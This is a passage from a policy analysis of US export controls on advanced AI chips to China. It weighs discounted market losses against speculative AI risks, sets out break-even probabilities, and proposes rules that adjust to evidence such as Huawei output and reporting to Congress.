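The long-run market loss would occur gradually, and governments usually discount future money, counting a dollar next year as worth less than a dollar today. Suppose American firms lose $10 billion of profit a year for ten years, starting in the sixth year from now. The total is $100 billion, but its present value is about $74 billion at a discount rate of 3 per cent and $50 billion at 7 per cent.

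Discounting shrinks future harms in the same way. At 7 per cent, a $10 trillion harm three years from now has a present value of about $8.2 trillion, and one 15 years from now about $3.6 trillion. With $30 billion of immediate lost profit added to the $50 billion, the break-even probability is about 1 point for the earlier harm and 2.2 points for the later one. At 3 per cent the difference is smaller, 1.1 points compared with 1.6. Discounting gives people who expect the harm soon another reason to support the controls, since it would come before most of the lost sales.

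Officials should keep the discount rate separate from the chance that transformative AI arrives late or never. The 30 per cent in the example already accounts for that uncertainty, so raising the discount rate because forecasts are unreliable would count it twice. A high rate is also harder to defend when the feared harm is deaths in a war rather than lost profits, because some people would say that a death in 2040 matters as much as one in 2027.

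### Probabilities that nobody can measure

Any figure for how much a ban reduces the risk is a judgment. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from millions of past cases, but there are no past cases of transformative AI.

Dividing the judgment into steps can at least show where people disagree. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that transformative AI arrives in time. If it does, they see a 20 per cent chance that the ban decides whether the United States keeps a useful lead, and a 20 per cent chance that keeping the lead prevents the harm. Multiplying the three gives 1.2 per cent, slightly above the 1 point needed to justify the full $100 billion. Someone who halves the last two estimates gets 0.3 per cent, which only just covers the lost profit. If both accept the $70 billion market loss, they reach opposite conclusions about the ban, even though they have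 the same forecast for transformative AI and may not feel very far apart on the rest.

If $10 trillion is at stake, even a tiny, made-up probability can make almost any control look worthwhile. A critic can just as easily make a control look harmful by claiming, without evidence, that it raises the chance of war by half a percentage point. Officials should ask both sides to explain how a control would change the risk and what evidence would show that they were wrong. Quah's paper raises the related question of how to tell whether national security is guiding good economic policy or being used to justify bad policy.

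Banning Blackwell sales while allowing small, reviewable sales of unwanted older chips does fairly well on Sullivan and Feldman's test, which is whether a policy avoids disaster in the most dangerous futures. It gives up some revenue if AI turns out to be less important than expected, but it avoids selling China millions of the best chips if AI turns out to be decisive. It does worst if China replaces Nvidia's chips quickly and would have kept buying them without the ban.

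### Rules that adjust to evidence

The 2018 act requires the control system to be predictable but also flexible enough to respond to new threats, with a process for regularly updating the list of controlled goods. Officials can reconcile these aims by announcing in advance what evidence would change a rule and when they will review it.

| New evidence | Effect on the case for a ban |
|---|---|
| American buyers leave older chips unsold | Weaker for those chips, because a blocked export is a real lost sale |
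| American buyers face long delays | Stronger, because blocked chips quickly find other buyers |
| Huawei sells comparable chips in large numbers | Weaker, because the ban denies China less |
| AI takes over more AI research | Stronger, because a short lead may be worth more |
| Chinese models keep up despite a much larger compute gap | Weaker, because compute seems to matter less |

The diffusion rule included a simple schedule of this kind for countries other than China. An approved operator's allowance in a given country was to rise from the equivalent of about 40,000 H200s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. Companies could plan around those figures, but the allowance was set to grow on fixed dates, regardless of what happened with AI or smuggling. Phillips-Robins and Tan's proposal is more responsive because it would tie the quality limit to the best chips that China makes in commercial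 quantities.

A rule tied to evidence also gives people a reason to manipulate the evidence. Huawei could exaggerate its output to persuade Washington to allow better American chips, or Beijing could understate it to make the controls seem effective. American exporters have a reason to report that they have plenty of chips for customers at home. BIS would need several sources for each measure, such as memory shipments, factory output and chip tests. It should also avoid changing the rules with every new estimate, because rule changes can be expensive, as Nvidia found with the chips it redesigned for China.

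BIS could publish this evidence in its required annual report to Congress, which may include a classified annex. The report could give a range for the cost of the controls, an estimate of the compute they deny China and the reduction in risk that would justify them. Congress may also set a deadline for a decision. The ban on Blackwell sales in the December text of the AI Overwatch Act would last 18 months, so if the bill becomes law around the new year, the government will have to decide by the middle of 2028 whether to keep the ban.
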